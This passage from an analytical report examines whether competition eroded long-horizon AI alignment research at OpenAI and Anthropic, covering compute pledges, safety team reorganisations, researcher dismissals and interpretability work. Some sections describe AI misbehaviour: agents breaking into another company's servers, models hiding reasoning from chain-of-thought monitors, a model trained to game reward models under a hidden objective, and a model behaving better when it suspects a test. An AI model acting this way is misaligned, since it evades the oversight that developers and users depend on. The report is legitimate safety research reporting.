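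The experiment had some product relevance, though not much. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a successful method would be useful before superhuman systems existed, since companies could align current models with less human effort. They added that researchers could study the question without the most expensive models. But they did not recommend using any of their methods in a product yet. The team could offer OpenAI a promising research direction and a warning about RLHF, which the company was using to train ChatGPT.

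### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to tell Altman. Staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, and the company rehired Altman in less than a week. Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people who told Fortune magazine that he never returned to work. They denied reports that he had kept leading the team from a distance, and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving.

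OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike posted "I resigned" the same day. He gave his reasons on 17 May. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, had sometimes struggled for compute, and was finding its research increasingly hard to do. He later joined Anthropic.

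After the resignations, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. OpenAI may have lost very few people, but the programme had lost its two leaders, its separate budget and its claim to be the company's main effort on the problem. Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months.

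In a public reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making future models safe.

There is a reasonable case for their view. Christiano's early work on debate suffered because it started before models were large enough, and a company that studies each new model closely will learn about failures that nobody predicted. But research on future models can also include close study of current ones. The weak-to-strong experiment was empirical work on existing models, including GPT-4. Unlike product testing, it examined a situation that current products do not yet create. Tight feedback is hard to arrange for that kind of research, and work that depends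 on such feedback will tend to move towards problems that users can complain about.

### What people said about the compute

Leike complained about compute under his own name, but most of the other evidence comes from anonymous sources. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it close to 20 per cent of the compute that the company had secured by July 2023. The team instead received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, so in practice the team had no reserved compute.

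OpenAI researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

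One person also told Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

The New Yorker gave a more specific figure in April 2026, citing four people who put the team's share at between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of it was on the oldest cluster of machines, but OpenAI disputed this account of the hardware. According to Tech Brew's summary, the investigation drew on internal memos that Sutskever had compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former safety lead. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, a competitor, left OpenAI before the team existed, so his notes cannot confirm how much compute it received.

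The hardware detail matters because "compute" can mean the number of processors or the amount of calculation they perform. A team with 2 per cent of the processors, running at half the speed of everyone else's, would have only about 1 per cent of the calculation. A company and its researchers could therefore quote different percentages for the same allocation and both be correct.

The two investigations support each other, but some people may have spoken to both, so the ten sources may not be ten different people. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never used it, and that it would change the paperwork.

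In July 2024 the Office of Senator Brian Schatz published a letter in which five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20 per cent commitment. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating to safety research if not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold its promise, which he described as 20 per cent of its computing resources for safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than a single team, but he did not give the percentage that OpenAI was dedicating.

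The original announcement supports part of Kwon's account, since it expected many teams to contribute, but it expected them to contribute to aligning superintelligence. "Safety-related research" is a much wider category, which could include preventing misuse of the current ChatGPT. If that work counts, OpenAI could meet its commitment entirely with product-relevant safety work. Product-relevant work would then displace long-horizon alignment research, as the claim about competition predicts, and the published total for safety would not reveal it.

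### What 20 per cent could have meant

Because the pledge covered compute "secured to date", the pledged compute's share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more. If the compute available each year tripled, a first-year capacity of 1 would be followed by 3, 9 and 27. This rate is illustrative, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check it. The table applies the readings of the pledge that Kahn's source described, with the last one starting at 1 per cent.

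| Year | Total compute | 20% of first-year capacity every year | 5% of it every year | 1% of it for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% of total | 5.0% of total | 1.0% of total |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 40 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The pledge comes to 2 per cent of the compute the company uses over the four years on the most generous of these readings, and half of 1 per cent on the other two, though it sounds like a fifth. Even if most of the work is left until the last year, it requires less than 1 per cent of that year's total.

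OpenAI had promised the team more than 1 to 2 per cent of its total compute, because the team existed only during the first year, when the pledge would have made up its largest share of the total. If capacity grew smoothly at the same rate, it would have been about 2.5 times its original size after ten months. An annual 20 per cent of the original capacity would by then have been 8 per cent of the total, and an annual 5 per cent would have been 2 per cent. Averaged over the ten months, the shares would have been about 12 and 3 per cent.

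A share of 1 to 2 per cent is therefore far below what the team should have received on the first reading. On the second, it is low on average but could have been close to the promised level by the end. On the third, it is ahead of schedule. The result also depends on whether the 1 to 2 per cent was a share of OpenAI's compute at the time or in July 2023, and on whether "secured" included processors that the company had ordered but not yet received. If those processors counted, the promised amount was larger than in any of these examples.

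The available figures are not enough to determine whether OpenAI kept the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could fall behind early and still catch up. It also did not publish how much compute it had secured, how much it used on aligning superintelligence, or which projects it counted. Other teams could still use the remainder if OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence. But if it pledged the compute to the Superalignment team itself, it could not keep the pledge after the team was gone, unless it had already delivered the full amount, which Kahn's sources deny.

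The refused requests and Leike's statement are evidence that the team was short of compute, however one calculates the 20%. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge is harder to judge. Anyone who joined in 2023 expecting the team to get a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have had good reason to feel misled.

### Commercial pressure and its rivals

Later sworn testimony partly supports Leike's view that products were to blame. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company over its departure from its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News.

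Campbell's testimony is useful evidence about the company's direction, but she was not a member of Superalignment and was not describing its budget. The Mendocino Voice also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, several months after it had done so. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late and gave no verdict on the merits of the larger accusation against the company, as DLN News (2026) explained. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk plans to appeal.

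Nobody has shown where the compute that the team was refused went, and Kahn does not report whether managers gave it to ChatGPT's users, to the training of the next model or to other research. Competition could explain any of these choices, but through different kinds of pressure. Customers waiting for a product are an immediate problem that any manager can see. Training a more capable model is, like alignment research, a bet on the future, so choosing it over alignment research is better evidence of what leaders valued than of how long they were willing to wait.

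Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis in November 2023. With Sutskever gone, they said, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. This suggests that the shortage worsened because the team's position inside OpenAI had changed after one of its leaders tried and failed to remove the chief executive. Competition from other companies had not suddenly intensified that month.

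Sutskever testified that he spent a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If that year ended with the vote in November, he was already collecting evidence when he and Leike announced the team. The pledge would then have depended from the start on cooperation between Sutskever and Altman while Sutskever was preparing a case against him. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had little financial reason to damage the company.

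One source disagreed with the others and told Kahn that the compute problems had existed from the start. If this single account is right, Sutskever could not secure the promised share even when he was chief scientist and sat on the board, and his departure worsened an existing shortage. That is compatible with the other sources' claim that the problems worsened after November. A slow start also has an innocent explanation. Only about four and a half months passed between the announcement and the crisis, enough for one or two quarterly budgets, and a new team may need time before it can use a large allocation.

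Altman's views were another influence. Tech Brew reported that he told the New Yorker, in an interview for its investigation, that his outlook did not fit much of traditional AI safety. He promised only that OpenAI would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". A chief executive who doubts the value of a research programme might cut it even without competition. He made the remark years after the team had gone, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2023.

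Commercial pressure is also hard to separate from the board crisis in which the team lost its sponsor. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, helped decide how the crisis ended. It proposed to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, The Star reported. That offer gave the staff somewhere to go and made the threat of a mass departure believable. The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, which would have ended the competition between the two companies. The company instead rehired Altman, and two independent directors resigned. Campbell testified that she worried because their replacements lacked the same kind of experience with safety.

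Amodei's notes describe an earlier case of an investor limiting a safety commitment. According to Tech Brew, his main safety demand in 2019 was a clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. As Microsoft's investment was closing, Amodei found that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger under this clause. The notes are one participant's record, and he now competes with OpenAI, but they suggest that commercial partners had some control over OpenAI's safety promises well before ChatGPT intensified competition.

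The power to delay a release fits this case least well of the four possible explanations. OpenAI gave Superalignment a research problem, while separate teams worked on the safety of current products. Superalignment competed for processors, but no one has reported that its findings delayed a launch. The team's work was both far from a payoff and weakly relevant to products. Either characteristic could explain the refusals, and their effects can't be separated in this case. Internal sponsorship best explains why the shortage worsened when it did.

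None of this explains why OpenAI made such a large promise. By July 2023, ChatGPT had been a success for more than half a year, and rivals were trying to catch up. Leike and Sutskever may have persuaded the company that the problem was urgent, or the promise may have been attractive for its immediate benefits. The announcement was also a job advertisement, aimed at excellent machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and AIwire reported that Leike publicly stressed that "20% of compute is not a small amount". A company gains recruits and goodwill on the day it makes such a pledge, but has to honour it quarter by quarter, whenever another team wants the same processors. That difference in timing would lead to broken or shrinking promises even if everyone had been sincere when they made them.

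OpenAI's internal budgets for the second half of 2023 could settle much of the disagreement. If Superalignment's allocation was small in both quarters and its requests for more failed before November, the shortage began before the team lost its sponsor. If the allocation grew until the board dispute and then stopped growing, the dispute was the main cause of the shortage. OpenAI has not published the budgets or a record of the requests.

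## OpenAI's safety teams and alignment research after 2024

When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, it gave the remaining staff other jobs in the company, where they may or may not have continued their research. OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several more teams that worked on safety or on its mission, and each change has raised the same doubt. But these teams did quite different work, and little of it was long-horizon alignment research.

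| Date of change | Unit | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Policy advice on preparing for AGI | It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. |
| By February 2026 | Mission Alignment, created in September 2024 | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams. |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Aligning current models and testing them for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, citing faster release cycles, and Johannes Heidecke, the unit's head, left. |
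| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, created in 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic risks before release | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. OpenAI says the team still exists. |

Neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment fits the definition of long-horizon alignment research, although their names suggest technical research groups. AGI Readiness, Brundage's group, worked on policy. When he resigned, he complained that AI companies were cutting corners on safety, without singling out OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who testified in Musk's lawsuit, had been a member of his group.

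Mission Alignment was small. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become OpenAI's "chief futurist". He had left OpenAI by mid-August. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* groups both teams with Superalignment as parts of a long-term research effort that OpenAI has dismantled. This probably overstates how much research ended with the two teams. But OpenAI did lose people whose job was to think about the company's direction, and they might have defended long-horizon research when others wanted its resources.

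### Safety moves under research

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered model alignment, reward systems that rely on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and head of alignment, and had added safety to her title.

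PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays Wired's account of the memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that he wanted safety staff to influence models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

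Glaese already ran alignment, so the merger put teams concerned with current models under the person responsible for alignment research, rather than simply placing alignment under people who build products. That could help long-horizon work by giving it a senior sponsor with more staff, but it could also leave her with so many launches to supervise that research is delayed. Stan notes that OpenAI had already moved its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years, so the earlier arrangement either didn't last or didn't go far enough.

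Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* sets out the general arguments for and against such mergers. By the end of development, others have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model, so safety staff who work alongside the developers can catch problems sooner than those who arrive at the end. But an independent team can oppose the people whose job is to make the model faster and more capable, and it is less clear who will do that when the two jobs overlap.

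Chen's reasoning about release cycles can support either side. Suppose a safety group of 50 people has 600 person-months a year, and each launch takes 100. Two launches a year leave 400 person-months for research, while four leave only 200 with the same staff and budget. If integrating the group earlier cuts the work on each launch to 60 person-months, four launches leave 360. This would recover most of the lost research time, provided that managers did not use the saved time for more launches.

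### The dispute over Preparedness

Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before OpenAI released them. In 2024 the company moved him to a different research role. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the post and became an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI said at the time that it had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that Sandhini Agarwal chaired. She left in July 2026.

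The next head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about six months. Adnkronos, relaying the Financial Times, reports that he stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for separate risks, such as biological and cyber threats.

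OpenAI denied this and told reporters that it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget apologised for the first version of its article in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. Constantin added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but left the original article in place. She pointed out that OpenAI did not dispute the division of responsibilities and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

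The two accounts agree that the work continues, that different people lead different parts of it, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a team still exists when it no longer has its own head. Constantin thinks the practical loss is that no single team sees all of the work. Jain could still see all of it, since all three leaders report to her, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

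The Preparedness team reviewed models that OpenAI was about to sell, and its results were useful within weeks, so a distant payoff can't explain whatever happened to the team. If OpenAI did weaken it, the team's power to delay a release is a more plausible cause. The Financial Times also connects the change with the planned share sale, which suggests pressure from investors. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed its Sora video app.

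However, release review seems to have kept some of its authority. In August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks, and it moved parts of the model's testing into more isolated environments. It later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was unreliable. OpenAI would have been less likely to do these things if it had stripped its reviewers of authority, though the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, had also made caution easier to defend.

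The departures are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, alongside the chief revenue officer and other business executives. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted new leaders who could overtake Anthropic among business customers. This is direct evidence that competition affected appointments at OpenAI, but mainly commercial ones. As Tom's Guide cautions, nothing links the safety leaders' reasons for leaving to one another.

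### Research on written reasoning

The clearest example of OpenAI's continuing long-horizon research is its work on models' written reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. People who read these steps may notice that a model is planning something harmful or dishonest. Monitorability is the extent to which they can rely on the chain of thought to detect such plans.

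This research has both immediate and long-term uses. Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face incident from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that monitoring chains of thought might also be one of the few effective ways to supervise superhuman models, the problem it had once assigned to Superalignment. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes interpretability, the main alternative, as valuable but not yet able to provide practical techniques for supervising a model's behaviour.

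The method is limited because nobody has established that a model's written reasoning fully reflects how it reaches its answer. And if developers train a model by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning while pursuing something else.

OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability* and later released the accompanying tests for others to use. It also published unwelcome findings about a flagship product, GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, a document that describes its abilities and risks, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by Understanding AI. It also reports that Astra can control its own chain of thought better than its predecessors.

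Astra also needs less written reasoning. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if Fable 5.1 solved 20 per cent of such tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve about 68 per cent (odds of 2.15 to 1).

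A change in Astra's design may be partly responsible. A language model passes information through a stack of layers and then writes one token, which is a word or part of a word. With recurrent depth, which OpenAI introduced in Astra, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it writes a token. A model that runs 100 layers twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

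A simplified calculation shows why this worries safety researchers. Suppose a problem takes 20,000 consecutive steps of computation and each pass through a layer counts as one step. A model with 100 layers would write about 200 tokens before answering. If it ran every layer twice, it would need about 100 tokens, and if it ran every layer ten times, about 20. The relationship is less exact in real models, but more computation between tokens generally leaves less text for a person to read.

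Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the change has been modest so far, and Astra may write less partly because more capable models need fewer notes. Critics worry more about later models that use the technique heavily. Pachocki shares some of that concern. He has called monitorability fragile, said it is getting worse, and written that he wants to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor.

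If only one company gives up recurrent depth, it alone bears the alignment tax, which is the extra memory and money it needs and the performance it loses. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this obstacle. Several OpenAI researchers therefore wanted an agreement between companies. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

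OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses "long-horizon" for models that work on one task for a long time, not for research with a distant payoff. During limited internal use of such a model, staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, changed the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This work was clearly product-relevant, and it is good evidence for the benefits of integration, since researchers could study an unreleased model and their findings changed it.

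### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before joining the company, they had started the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors, and its co-authors came from several competing laboratories. OpenAI was therefore still recruiting people with long-horizon interests in 2025, a year after it disbanded Superalignment.

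Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work at OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak co-authored the company's safety strategy and investigated why Astra's monitorability dropped. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied how models become misaligned. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

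The most detailed account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called all three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

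The researchers say the company gave them different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, removed secrets from what he shared and kept his managers informed. |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked it to remove the access, opened the message by mistake and reported it within minutes. |

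All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say they never received a written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising concerns about monitorability, and Balesni believes it dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects that account. Its first statement, carried in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, accused the three of handling sensitive information outside company procedures. A longer statement on 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, refers to a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter but does not describe it. OpenAI said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for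 doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but also had other reasons for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself.

Neither side's explanation is absurd. Model designs are valuable secrets, and a company can reasonably dismiss staff who share them. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of employees, it excluded model architectures for fear of leaks. But OpenAI has made a serious accusation without giving enough detail for anyone to assess it. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation more than any new evidence.

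The conflict matters to the claim about competition even if OpenAI's account is correct. An agreement not to build unmonitorable models requires researchers at rival companies to discuss designs that their employers want to keep secret. Competition can therefore obstruct this work, even without reducing its budget, by making these conversations dangerous for the researchers. The same secrecy limits outside review. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face incident, while OpenAI says Glaese wanted to protect the company's intellectual property.

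Korbak had written on 11 September that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was very happy that it let him say so. After his dismissal, he told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. OpenAI replied that critical debates happen every day and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It has since reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

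### Did the research end or move?

OpenAI continued long-horizon alignment research after it disbanded Superalignment. It hired specialists and let them study its most advanced models and publish results that reflected badly on Astra. The person who ran alignment gained authority over the safety teams. It is less clear how much of this research would have continued if it had not also helped OpenAI understand current models.

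Monitorability research survived with three of the four possible protections: it is useful now as well as later, it helps engineers find faults, and the chief scientist publicly supports it. Its weakness is that acting on the results could mean rejecting a design that makes models better and cheaper. OpenAI released Astra with lower monitorability even though some employees had measured the problem and others were alarmed by it. The published evidence doesn't show whether they lost an argument or persuaded the company to use less recurrent depth than it otherwise would have.

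It would be better to measure how much time and compute go to questions unrelated to the next release, and whether those amounts hold up in the weeks before a launch, than to count safety staff. The example of the 50-person group suggests that a headcount would not settle the matter. Superalignment's compute requests failed even while it had its own leaders and a public promise. Without a separate budget, a similar shortage could occur inside a larger group and nobody outside would notice, because there would be no team to complain and no pledge to compare it with. Records of requests and refusals would show whether integration had improved access to compute or only hidden the competition for it.

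It would also help to know what Superalignment's former members or their successors work on now. If they have run larger versions of the weak-to-strong experiments on newer models, the programme continued elsewhere. If they spend most of their time correcting failures that appear in internal testing, the programme ended even though its researchers moved to other teams.

The strongest test of alignment researchers' influence would be a decision that put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, such as accepting a slower or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable. If OpenAI makes that choice, integration has given the researchers real power over development. The company has released its monitorability tests, so it could publish comparable results for each new model and explain the design choices behind any change. If those results are carefully measured and published but monitorability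 keeps falling, the research will have continued without much effect on what the company builds.

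## Anthropic's interpretability and alignment research

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its researchers published their first study of the internal workings of language models that December, when the company had nothing to sell. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The interpretability programme continued as the company grew. If competition reliably made companies abandon research with distant benefits, the programme should have shrunk or changed its purpose by now.

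### Features and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Anthropic's researchers interpret these by looking for features. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, or a direction in the space of activations, that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular bridge. Examining one neuron at a time, by finding the text that makes its activation large, often fails because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things.

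*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave a likely reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. But if A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

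An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), explained how models with at most two layers copy patterns from earlier in a text. Neither study involved a commercially viable model.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, pulled overlapping features apart with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a small selection of features. It first calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation *x*:

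*f*_i = max(0, *w*_i · *x* + *b*_i)

Here *w*_i and *b*_i are numbers that the autoencoder learns for feature *i*. It then adds up the directions *d*_i of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant *c*:

*x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*_i *d*_i

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms. In the form that Anthropic's researchers used in 2024, it is:

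loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*_i ‖*d*_i‖

The reconstruction term, ‖*x* − *x*′‖², measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each strength is multiplied by the length of *d*_i because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

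Suppose all feature directions have length 1, and one feature of strength 4 reconstructs an activation with a squared error of 1, while ten features with a total strength of 9 reduce the error to 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the loss is 3.0 for the single feature and 4.6 for the ten, so training favours the single feature. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 1.4 and 1.0, so training favours the ten. Researchers therefore have to choose between a more faithful description and a simpler one.

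The loss does not reward features for being understandable, so researchers check afterwards whether people can interpret them. They read the passages in which a feature is active and strengthen the feature to see how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model and extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Many had a clear meaning, including those for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language.

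### From a one-layer model to Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a model thousands of times larger. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was already selling. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. They found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in computer code. When they greatly strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

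The description was far from complete. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activations. Roughly two-thirds of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in the researchers' sample. Anthropic estimated that finding every feature with this approach would take much more compute than training Claude had. The public could use only a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge, and Anthropic put it online for about a day.

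*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another, to explain how the model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features alone doesn't explain. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, it activated candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. The paper reports that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

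### The first product uses

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools could help find a deliberately hidden problem. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then had four teams investigate it without knowing what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, so interpretability does not account for all of their success.

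Six months later, in September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability in a release decision. It said its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to include interpretability tests. According to the system card, Claude sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, which raised the possibility that it behaved well for that reason. Ordinary testing handles this problem badly. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with artificial situations, Claude misbehaved somewhat more often.

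This use has clear commercial value, because a company needs tests it can trust to know what it is selling. A year later, Anthropic warned prospective investors that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Interpretability had helped Anthropic measure the problem but hadn't removed it.

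Probes, a simpler technique than sparse autoencoders, have gone further into the product. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without first separating them into features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes using probes with other filters to catch attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already produced. They owe less to sparse autoencoders than to the general idea that activations contain readable information, so Anthropic's savings may not come from the programme's most ambitious method.

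Anthropic therefore funded interpretability for about three years and nine months before using it to assess a release. Under the assumptions for the hypothetical Project B, a firm would value a benefit delayed that long at about 30 per cent of its face value.

### Training models to deceive

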